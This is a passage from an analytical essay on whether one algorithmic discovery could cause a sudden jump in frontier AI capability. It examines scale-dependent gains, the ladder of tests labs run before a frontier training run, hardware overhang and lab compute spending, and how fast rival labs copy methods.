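Scale dependence makes a jump less likely when a lab finds a method early, because the gain arrives gradually as compute grows. But if nobody finds the method until compute has grown a great deal, the whole gain is available at once. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would provide a threefold gain today but a 100-fold gain if researchers discovered it later, with far more compute.

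At the imagined lab's usual pace, that is the difference between 4.4 and 18 months of progress. With a p of 0.4, the multiplier takes about five and a half years to grow from 3 to 100, while the largest training runs grow about 6,400-fold. During those years the lab's models are worse than they could have been, and the late discovery makes up the difference in one step. It takes the lab no further than an early discovery would have.

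Forethought thinks a method this good is unlikely to stay hidden for that long, because the gain gets easier to notice as it grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a very bad version of it would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and researchers could hardly miss a gain that large.

The Transformer was also cheap to find. Its advantage was already 7.9-fold in models so small that Gundlach's team ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a type of chip from 2017. Many university groups could afford that. The modified LSTM suggests that there may also be more than one way to get much of the same gain, although its designers could learn from years of Transformer research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that researchers corrected the scaling-law mistake of 2020 fairly soon after models became large enough for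 it to matter.

These reasons are weaker for a method that does worse than the old one in small experiments. Gundlach's team raises this possibility, and mixture-of-experts models are a mild example. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs. Mixture-of-experts models that used 10 or 20 million parameters at a time consistently did worse than dense models, so a researcher who tested the idea only in those runs would have dropped it. From 50 million upwards they often did better, even with poorly chosen settings. With much more training text, the small models did about as well as those using 50 million parameters, so total compute seems to matter more than model size.

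That crossover came at a scale almost anyone can afford. A crossover near the frontier would be harder to find, since only a few labs could run the test. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach's results are evidence against this for the Transformer, which was clearly better at very small scales.

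We can estimate how large a gain could stay hidden. Suppose labs test new ideas in runs that use 1% of the compute of their largest models, and drop any idea that doesn't beat the old method. A method that starts to outperform the old one at some amount of compute will pass the test only when the largest models use 100 times that amount. If p is 0.4, the gain at full size is by then 100 to the power 0.4, or about 6-fold. The table shows this hidden gain for different values of p and test sizes, and converts it to months of progress at the imagined lab's pace.

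| How fast the multiplier grows with compute | Tests at 1% of full size | Tests at 0.01% of full size |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 (mixture of experts, from the estimates of Krajewski and colleagues) | 1.3-fold, 1 month | 1.7-fold, 2 months |
| p = 0.4 (LSTM to Transformer) | 6-fold, 7 months | 40-fold, 15 months |
| p = 1 (hypothetical) | 100-fold, 18 months | 10,000-fold, 37 months |

A jump of several years would therefore require a method whose loss falls much faster with compute than the Transformer's, and labs that had tested it only in tiny runs. Labs can catch such a method earlier by testing it at several sizes. By comparing the slopes of the two methods' losses, they can see that the new one will eventually overtake the old one, even while it still performs worse.

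## How long does a promising idea take to reach a frontier model?

Labs rarely use a new method in their largest model right away. A full training run occupies a large share of a lab's computers for weeks or months, and a method that fails late in the run can waste most of that time. Researchers therefore test the method in a small model, then in larger and larger ones, and use it at the frontier only if it keeps working. This series of tests is the scale-up ladder. Until the imagined lab finishes these tests, the tenfold gain exists only in test models.

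### The steps of the ladder

A researcher first trains two small models, one with the new method and one without, and compares their losses. These runs use little compute, so a lab can try many ideas and drop the weak ones.

Small tests mislead when the researcher tunes the new method more carefully than the old one. One example concerns Muon, an optimizer that spread quickly after 2024. In July, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reported that Muon trained models of 72 million to 930 million parameters substantially faster with a gentler form of weight decay, the technique that keeps a model's parameters from growing too large. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) repeated the comparison on models small enough to train on a single chip. The new version had an efficiency multiplier of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but only 1.03 after Xin tuned each version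 separately. At the imagined lab's pace, that reduces the gain from about seven weeks of progress to less than four days.

Next, the researchers repeat the test at several sizes and fit a trend to see whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording and comparing experiments on model design, trains each design at five amounts of compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and fits a scaling law to the results. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) tested a design that runs text through the same layers several times, training four pairs of models of increasing size to check that the design's advantage was not limited to small models. Predictions from small runs can be very good. OpenAI said that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute or less.

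In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said that researchers have long lists of ideas and the hard part is choosing which ones deserve larger tests, because a change that helps small models can hurt large ones. Performance trends across model sizes have held very well for some designs but not for others. Douglas also thinks this is why labs have to keep training big models. A lab that spends all its effort on making small models more efficient may end up with methods that don't scale.

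The third step is a larger test that combines the method with everything else the lab uses. Researchers need this test partly because improvements overlap, as Gundlach's team found, and partly because some problems appear only at large scale. Muon, for example, relies on an approximate calculation. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the version that works in small experiments stays accurate enough for most layers of much larger models, but fails in some late layers at frontier scale unless developers adjust it. The best settings also change with size. When Xin used the two smallest sizes to predict the best weight decay for the third, the prediction was 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, and the error reduced performance by about as much as the new method improved it.

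Frontier labs don't publish how large these tests are. One observer outside the labs guesses that they typically validate a method using at least 1% of the final run's compute. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that means tests of at least 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rare public example of a whole ladder. The team tested each change to its recipe on models of about 300 million to 6 billion parameters before training Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time. If the team gave each model an amount of text proportional to its active parameters, the smallest tests used about a six-thousandth of the final run's compute and the largest about a fifteenth. These fractions fit the observer's guess, though Beam is probably much smaller than the largest models.

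The lab starts the full run only after this, usually with several new methods at once because a separate run for each would cost too much. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on the company's 2,048 chips. Post-training follows. For Beam, its main part was a four-week reinforcement learning run on 10,500 chips. A lab can't skip this stage, because a raw model only continues text, and a method that improves pretraining may not help with post-training. The lab then runs safety tests before release, and it may choose to hold back a finished model. OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning models long before it released the first one.

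### Do small experiments predict large gains?

Small experiments are often unreliable, Henry Josephson argued in a May 2025 guest post for Epoch AI. If they were reliable, a lab could skip most of the ladder. His team divided past advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, its name for scale-dependent methods that do little or even hurt in small models. Three compute-independent advances together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the team's small models. Josephson estimated that the most important compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, and suggested that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms. He concluded that finding the next such advance will take a lot of compute.

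A critic on LessWrong replied that this argument confuses the size of a gain with the ability to predict it. Researchers had found the three largest advances in the post, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention, in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below a frontier run. If researchers can see a gain growing with scale in small models, they can extrapolate it to larger ones. The critic also objected that the team had tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention, and had used the wrong measure. Multi-query attention is meant to make a model cheaper to run by reducing the data it must keep in memory while it writes, but the team had measured training loss.

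The team's preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), partly answers the second objection. The team trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and also tested sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some of the earlier words.

| Method | Efficiency multiplier, 50 million parameters | Efficiency multiplier, 110 million parameters |
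|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Three compute-independent methods together | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Two sizes are too few to settle much, and the team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although full training of the larger model takes about 600,000. Still, I think the results help the critic's case. Both compute-dependent methods did worse than the ordinary design at both sizes, but a researcher who compared the sizes would have seen them improve quickly with size. The preprint also describes the original 2019 tests of multi-query attention, in which a small translation model produced text about 12 times faster, so anyone who measured speed would have seen the benefit at once.

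*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, and Barnett warns that proving a method at scale may take far more compute than inventing it.

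So Josephson is probably wrong that discovering the big advances took a lot of compute, but right that validating them did. The critic also conceded that the secret methods in current frontier models may be harder to predict from small runs than these older ones. Labs have adapted by using more compute for their small experiments. A few hundred modern chips running for a week supply about 10²³ FLOP, more than a thousand times what the Transformer's inventors used.

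The scale-up from an idea's first published experiment to a full training run may also be getting larger. Barnett found that the compute behind new innovations grows about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that need almost none. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If both trends continue, the ratio of compute between the full run and the first published experiment will double every year.

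### Attention took years and Muon took months

Two methods with a public history show how much the time from idea to frontier model can vary. The first is attention, which lets a network draw directly on relevant earlier words. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a recurrent translation network, which read text in order as the LSTM does. In June 2017 a team at Google removed the recurrent part and built the Transformer around attention. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the basic Transformer needed about a twentieth of the compute of the best earlier system for translating English into French. OpenAI then trained larger and larger Transformers on general text, and reached GPT-3 in mid-2020.

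Muon began in public contests to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In early results listed in *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the method cut the record training time for a standard image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one chip, and it trained a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $175.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed in February 2025 with Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to add weight decay and adjust how far each parameter moves in a step for Muon to work at this size. It reported that Muon was twice as efficient in pretraining as AdamW, the standard optimizer, but only matched AdamW in fine-tuning an existing public model. In July 2025 the company released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model also trained with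 Muon.

| Date | Model | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Recurrent translation network with attention | 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| June 2017 | Transformer, larger version | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Late 2024 | Muon, model at the level of the largest GPT-2 | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| February 2025 | Muon, Moonlight | 10²³ FLOP |
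| July 2025 | Muon, Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Attention took nearly six years to get from its first test to GPT-3. Muon went through a similar increase in training compute in less than a year. One reason is that Muon replaces a single component, so developers could leave the rest of their recipe mostly unchanged, while the path from attention to GPT-3 needed several further ideas. Another is that computers capable of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run already existed when Muon appeared, whereas nobody was training language models at anything like that scale when attention was first tested in 2014.

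Muon still faced obstacles. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025) estimated that with the software then available, part of Muon's calculation would take about 24 seconds per step in a run like that of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest dense model of the time. Over the run's million or so steps, that adds up to nine months. This is less of a problem for mixture-of-experts models, because their layers consist of many smaller pieces. By 2026, Microsoft had used Muon for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Outsiders don't know when the leading American labs first tried Muon, or whether some already had something similar.

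The new weight decay for Muon is at a much earlier stage. Four months passed between the July 2026 proposal and Xin's test, and neither study tested it near frontier scale. Xin's results suggest that the gain left after careful tuning grows with model size, so it may exceed 1.03-fold in a large model. Finding out would require someone to fund a larger test.

### A delay alone does not shrink the jump

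Suppose the imagined lab finds its method in January and needs nine months to take it from the first small test to a released model, while the rest of its research continues as usual. In October its released models move nine months ahead of the trend, just as they would have in January without the ladder. The jump happens later but is just as large.

The delay gives the lab's staff months of warning that something big may be coming, so they can prepare safety tests or tell the government. Outside evaluators who work inside the company, as METR staff now do at Anthropic, can do the same. Customers and rivals would learn of the jump only when it happened, unless the lab worked as openly as Muon's developers did.

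The jump is smaller only if part of the improvement reaches users before the finished version does. If the lab releases a model in May with a rough version of the method, worth 3.2-fold, the trend gets two steps of about four and a half months each. This happened with attention, which Google Translate was using in a recurrent network by late 2016, more than half a year before the Transformer. Test models don't have this effect, even when a lab releases them, because they are too small to compete with frontier models. Moonlight, for example, was public but did not change what the best models could do.

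Other progress during the climb can also shrink the jump, but only if it captures part of the same gain as the new method.

The ladder can even make progress jumpier, because its last step is expensive and labs take it rarely. If the lab trains one frontier model a year, its best released model stays the same for 12 months and then improves by a year's worth of progress in one day, even if research is perfectly smooth. If the tenfold method is ready in time and comes on top of the usual gains, the new model has 200 times the effective compute of the old one, or 21 months of progress. Only nine of those months are a departure from the trend, but someone comparing the two models sees all 21.

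Smaller ideas can pile up in the same way. Five methods that each give a 1.6-fold gain would together give about tenfold if they didn't overlap, and outsiders couldn't easily distinguish them from one large insight. If gw is right that the break in OpenAI's loss came from two years of research reaching the models at once, that would be a real case. Labs soften this effect by improving their models through post-training between large runs. Competing labs also release at different times, so the frontier rises in smaller steps than any one lab's models do.

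### Anthropic's six-week delay

Labs can also pause near the top of the ladder on purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies should slow down enough to develop AI safely. He says that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

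*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the pause. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

For example, the imagined lab's effective compute usually grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks, with better software contributing a factor of 1.17 and more training compute a factor of 1.2. If the lab postpones a run by six weeks, keeps improving its methods, and uses the extra computing power that arrives in the meantime, the delayed model will have about 1.4 times the effective compute of the one it would have started on time. The lab's customers wait six weeks longer for a somewhat larger improvement, and the lab loses ground only to the extent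 that its research needed the delayed model.

Delays in using a new model for AI research matter more in these forecasts. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In the forecasting model, AI does much of the research, so withholding each better AI model slows work on the next one. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly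 worse.

These estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, so the exact number of days is not very reliable. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training, as it might have done anyway.

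## Is there idle hardware that a new method could use?

Once the imagined lab trusts its method, it has to decide how large a model to train. The nine-month figure is based on the amount of compute the lab had already planned to use. If the lab can find three times that amount, the jump will be larger.

Hardware overhang is computing power that already exists and that a new method could suddenly put to better use. Let h be the factor by which a lab can suddenly raise its training compute above trend. Effective compute then rises by m × h instead of m, and the formula for the worth of a method becomes

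months = 12 × ln(m × h) / ln(g)

If a new method makes compute 10 times as effective, and effective compute normally grows 20-fold a year, the method alone produces a jump equal to about 9 months of normal progress. Running it on 3 times as much hardware raises the jump to about 14 months, and 30 times as much raises it to about 23. In the thirtyfold case, the extra hardware contributes more of the jump than the method does.

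### How labs use their chips

There is no obvious stock of idle AI chips at the moment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes demand in November 2026 as continuing to outstrip supply. But labs could move a lot of their compute between running experiments, training the models they release, and serving users (inference).

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate relies on press reports of figures that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and it excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with those of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. At all three companies, most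 R&D compute spending went to things other than training the released models, such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share of it used for final training runs | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $2 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | unknown |
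| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | unknown |

The Anthropic figures come from projections that Epoch AI took from press reports near the end of 2025. OpenAI's split between R&D and inference has since moved toward inference, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at roughly even for 2025.

Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares in the United States, has newer numbers. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If nearly all of that $2.4 billion was compute, serving customers took about a quarter of the compute and infrastructure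 total, and most of the rest probably went to research and training. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but this exceeds the total, so it probably includes other costs.

If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, a lab that stopped all its experiments could in principle make those runs ten times larger. Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure spending rather than arithmetic performed, and that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do through failed jobs and waiting. Spending is probably the better measure for estimating h, because a chip moved to the final run would be about as busy as the chips already there.

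### How much larger could one run be?

A lab whose chips are all busy still gets the full efficiency multiplier on its next training run, because it does the same amount of arithmetic with a better method. Having no idle chips only means that the lab has to give something up to make the run larger.

To see how much, suppose the imagined lab has as many chips as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, an Nvidia chip, with a range from 842,000 to 1.7 million. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 30% of that. Over 90 days the whole fleet could therefore do about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the lab had planned a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the options look like this:

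| h | Size of the run | Share of the lab's chips for 90 days | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Worth of the tenfold method plus h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 4% | $190 million | 9 months |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11% | $560 million | 14 months |
| 10 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 36% | $1.9 billion | 18 months |
| 30 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 108% | $5.6 billion | 23 months |

These shares depend on how large the lab's runs already are. If the lab had planned a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, it could not triple that compute even with its whole fleet. But Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that a lab can own much more compute than it uses for one model.

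So h = 3 seems feasible. But it's hard to count the gain as part of the jump, because the lab could have tripled its run before it found the new method and gained the same 4.4 months. It chose not to because a larger model costs more to run for every user and the chips were needed for other work. A method that is ten times as efficient at every scale doesn't obviously change that choice, since tripling the compute triples effective compute under either method. The lab may even decide to save money by training an equally good model with a tenth of the compute.

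We can attribute h to an insight when the insight gives the lab a new reason to move chips. This could happen if the old method had stopped improving with scale, or if the new method's advantage grows with compute. With the Transformer's exponent of 0.4, a thirtyfold larger run would also raise the multiplier 3.9-fold, and the whole jump would be 28 months instead of 23.

OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-5, using less training compute than it had for GPT-4.5, although its total spending on R&D compute was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It was relying more on new post-training methods, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure left too little time to scale them up to GPT-4.5's level of compute. If the imagined lab rushed out its tenfold method with a third of its usual compute, h would be 1/3 and the jump would shrink to about 5 months.

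Training for longer on the same chips doesn't help much either. If the lab trains for a year instead of three months, h equals 4. That adds about five and a half months of progress but takes nine months longer.

To finish in 90 days, a run at h = 30 would also need about 1.3 million H100-equivalents working on one model. Chips that train a model together need very fast connections between them, but Anthropic's chips are spread across several cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that data centres for over a million chips need more than a gigawatt of power and take years to build.

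### What the lab gives up

If half of the imagined lab's compute goes to R&D, tripling the run takes about a seventh of its research compute for three months, and making the run ten times larger takes about two thirds. Most of the harm comes later, because the lab finds some new methods late or never. How bad that is depends on how far the discovery of new methods is limited by compute rather than by researchers' time.

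A lab that takes chips from customers loses revenue immediately. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute, including research compute, in the second quarter of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against $16.28 billion of revenue, so each dollar spent on serving them earned nearly seven. A lab would presumably cut its least profitable service first, so the first chips it took would cost it less than that average. Still, stopping all service for a quarter would have cost Anthropic about $17 billion.

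The price of diverting chips from customers has also risen quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows from the same filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Diverting chips costs less for a lab that is losing money on its customers than for one that has just become profitable.

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, although the company has been moving large customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending. In June 2026 it owed customers about $10.8 billion of service under existing contracts. That is less than one quarter's revenue, so I expect the lab to worry more about customers who can switch to a rival after a month of slow answers.

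Labs can quickly switch chips between training and serving models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, which suggests that some chips do both within a day. Forlini describes software that lets Anthropic distribute work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, though the company says that this took years of investment. A lab without such software might be unable to run its new method on much of its fleet until engineers rewrite the code.

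A lab can also rent more chips, but this can be expensive. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), the third-quarter figure includes $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost markedly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this spending to Anthropic's move from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

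Five billion dollars is close to the cost of the thirtyfold run in the table, before the premium for renting at short notice. So I don't think money alone rules out a large h for the richest labs. But they have other uses for new chips. *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute* reports that a deal with Elon Musk's company gave Anthropic access to 220,000 Nvidia chips at a site in Memphis within a month. If those chips perform like H100s, they could do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for h = 5. As an immediate result of the deal, Anthropic doubled paying users' usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool.

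### Clusters built for the old method

One might reply that hardware doesn't have to be idle to count as an overhang. Labs have built enormous clusters to train models with today's methods, and on this view, whoever finds a better method will be able to use all of that hardware.

This is correct about absolute size. A tenfold method adds far more effective compute when a lab applies it to 10²⁶ FLOP than it would have in 2020, when GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³. But the number of months gained depends on the ratio of new to old effective compute, and the trend already includes the cluster's size. With h = 1, the lab still gains nine months. A larger cluster makes the jump larger only if the multiplier grows with compute, as the Transformer's did, or if the new method can use chips that the old one could not.

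Pretraining a very large model requires many closely connected chips. In reinforcement learning, which Denain and Wu call inference-heavy, the model spends much of the time writing answers for the training process to score. A lab might be able to spread that work over chips in several places, including chips that serve customers during the day and are less busy at night. A new method that consisted mostly of such work could therefore have a larger h than a new design for pretraining, even at a lab with no idle clusters.

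There is also a general reason to doubt that large gains from existing hardware would go unused for long. AI Impacts considered whether a little more hardware might improve AI enormously, as greater size seems to have done for human brains. It argued that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly. A new algorithm could create one, but only if it could make good use of much more compute than labs had been using.

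### Running many copies

So far h has been about training, but a finished model also needs hardware to run on. AI Impacts describes the "deployment scaling" argument that once someone has built one advanced AI system, making a great many more takes little extra effort, so the world's total intelligence could leap shortly after the first one works.

AI Impacts argued that nearly all new software can run on existing computers, and that this rarely causes a jump. A new audio player, for example, could run on millions of computers the day it is finished, but each copy only replaces a slightly worse player, and people switch gradually because the old one works. AI Impacts concluded that easy copying can amplify an existing discontinuity, but that it is hard to see how copying could introduce one.

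About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 was already running AI models for around a billion people. When the imagined lab finishes its new model, that model will replace the old one on the same chips. If each copy needs as much hardware as before, the lab can run no more copies than before, and the change is as large as the difference between the two models. If the method also cuts the compute needed to run a model of the same quality by a factor of ten, the lab could run ten times as many copies. That would be a real increase, but it comes from the same tenfold gain, which the lab cannot fully use for both better models and more copies.

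A related argument, "train vs. test", holds that searching for a good design takes more compute than training it, and training takes more than running one copy. Whoever finds the design should therefore have enough hardware to train it quickly and then run vast numbers of copies. The claim about searching and training fits OpenAI in 2024, which spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs. The conclusion fails because running all the copies that customers want takes a lot of compute, even though running one takes little. AI Impacts considered this a variant of deployment scaling, but thought it more likely here that it had failed to understand a stronger form of the argument.

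The reply works only if the old system is just slightly worse than the new one. AI Impacts accepted that if someone had produced human-level software at the time, it would have been much better than what the world's computers were already running, and might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware. The effect would be largest if human-level AI needed only about one graphics card, as some people claim. But the insight would have caused the large step, and the existing hardware would have multiplied its effect.

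### What would create idle hardware?

A long pause in large training runs is the clearest way to get a large h. Suppose a government capped the size of training runs while companies kept buying chips, and the lab would otherwise have increased its training compute fivefold a year. Lifting the cap after eight months would allow h = 3, and lifting it after a little over two years would allow h = 30. During the pause, progress would come only from software, at fourfold a year in the worked case. A tenfold method with h = 30 would then be worth about four years of progress at that slower rate, instead of 23 months at the usual rate.

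In practice, experiments and customers would keep the lab's chips busy during the cap, so the lab would still have to take chips from that work for a larger run. Its researchers would also have no experience with runs above the cap. A cautious lab would scale up through several steps that it would normally have taken over those two years, rather than go straight to a run 30 times larger. Anthropic's six-week delay is far too short to matter in this way, since it corresponds to an h of about 1.2.

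A fall in demand could also leave hardware idle. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages roughly $110 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the chips, but much of its revenue "is not subject to long-term contractual commitments", according to a company statement quoted in Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). OpenAI also mostly rents chips under long contracts, so it keeps them for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

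If demand for AI collapsed, AI labs would have many idle chips that they had already paid for, and using them for a bigger training run would lose the labs very little revenue. A collapse looks unlikely right now because Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast. It would probably also make it harder to raise money for everything else a frontier model needs. But it would leave several labs with idle chips at once, and any of those labs could then find a method that uses the chips.

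Companies can also build ahead of need, because they have to order hardware long before they know what they will use it for. Epoch AI estimates that a lab can rent up to about $30 million worth of compute almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year. A new data centre usually takes one to two years, a very large one two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. Colossus, the cluster of over 100,000 chips built by Musk's AI company, was an exception and took only 122 days.

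Long lead times make it harder for a lab that finds a new method to add hardware suddenly, and they also make it more likely that someone has ordered too much. Epoch AI expected long lead times to slow the growth of compute, but by You's estimate Anthropic's spending still grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. When one company has spare capacity, others tend to rent it. SpaceX expanded its data centres rapidly and now rents some of them to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI models. Surplus hardware offered for rent doesn't stay idle for long, although a lab with a promising new method could bid for it.

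Other technologies have had overhangs. Part of the jump in computer chess, for instance, came from a faster test machine. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest on two graphics cards made for video games. Millions of people already owned such cards, but few researchers had thought of training neural networks on them.

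The nearest equivalent today is probably the AI hardware outside the frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's total, but their frontier labs may use only half of that share, with much of the rest going to cloud customers and recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. If one of these companies decided that a new method was worth taking compute from its other uses, it might double its lab's compute without buying more chips. With h = 2, the imagined lab's jump would grow from 9 months to 12.

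## What changes if rival labs learn the method quickly?

If rival labs learn the tenfold method quickly, the imagined lab will lose its lead sooner. People who expect gradual progress often point out that this spread of methods between labs, called diffusion, is fast in AI, so nobody stays ahead for long. But how long the lab stays ahead doesn't determine how far the best model in the world improves on the day the lab releases its own.

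Suppose the leading labs are level when one of them releases a model that uses the new method, and all of them keep improving at the usual pace. The release moves the frontier forward by nine months of ordinary progress and puts that lab nine months ahead of its rivals. Four months later, a rival releases a model that uses the same method. The first lab's lead is gone, but the frontier is still nine months ahead of its old trend. If the rival had copied the method in a week, the lead would have lasted a week, but the frontier would have jumped by the same amount.

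If rivals learn the method in four months rather than several years, the first company has much less time to exploit its advantage. But a government whose safety tests were designed for last month's models faces the same jump in capability, and it has more labs to watch.

A rival could release four months after the finder, even though the finder needed nine months to get from its first small test to a release. The rival saves time because it knows that the method works, so it can skip the dead ends. It may also start early, because researchers change employers and talk to each other while the finder is still testing. A rival that heard of the method five months before the finder's release would finish four months after it, even if it took the full nine months.

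### If the finder is a small lab

The nine-month step applies if the lab that finds the method trains models as large as any other lab's. If that lab had a tenth of the largest lab's training compute, the method would only let it catch up. The frontier would then advance when the largest lab copied the method, say four months later.

| Finder's training compute, compared with the largest lab's | Step in the frontier when the finder releases | Step when the largest lab copies the method |
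|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 months | none |
| One third | 5 months | 4 months |
| One tenth | none | 9 months |

If the lab that finds the method has a third of the leading lab's compute, the jump in capability is split into two smaller ones, the second coming when larger labs adopt the method. If it has a tenth, the jump comes only when larger labs adopt the method, and outsiders get four months' notice because the small lab's model is unusually good for its cost. Moonshot's use of the Muon optimizer was a little like the second case. Muon saved compute, but Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI roughly estimates for GPT-5, which was released a month later, and K2 scored well below GPT-5.

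### When diffusion smooths the frontier

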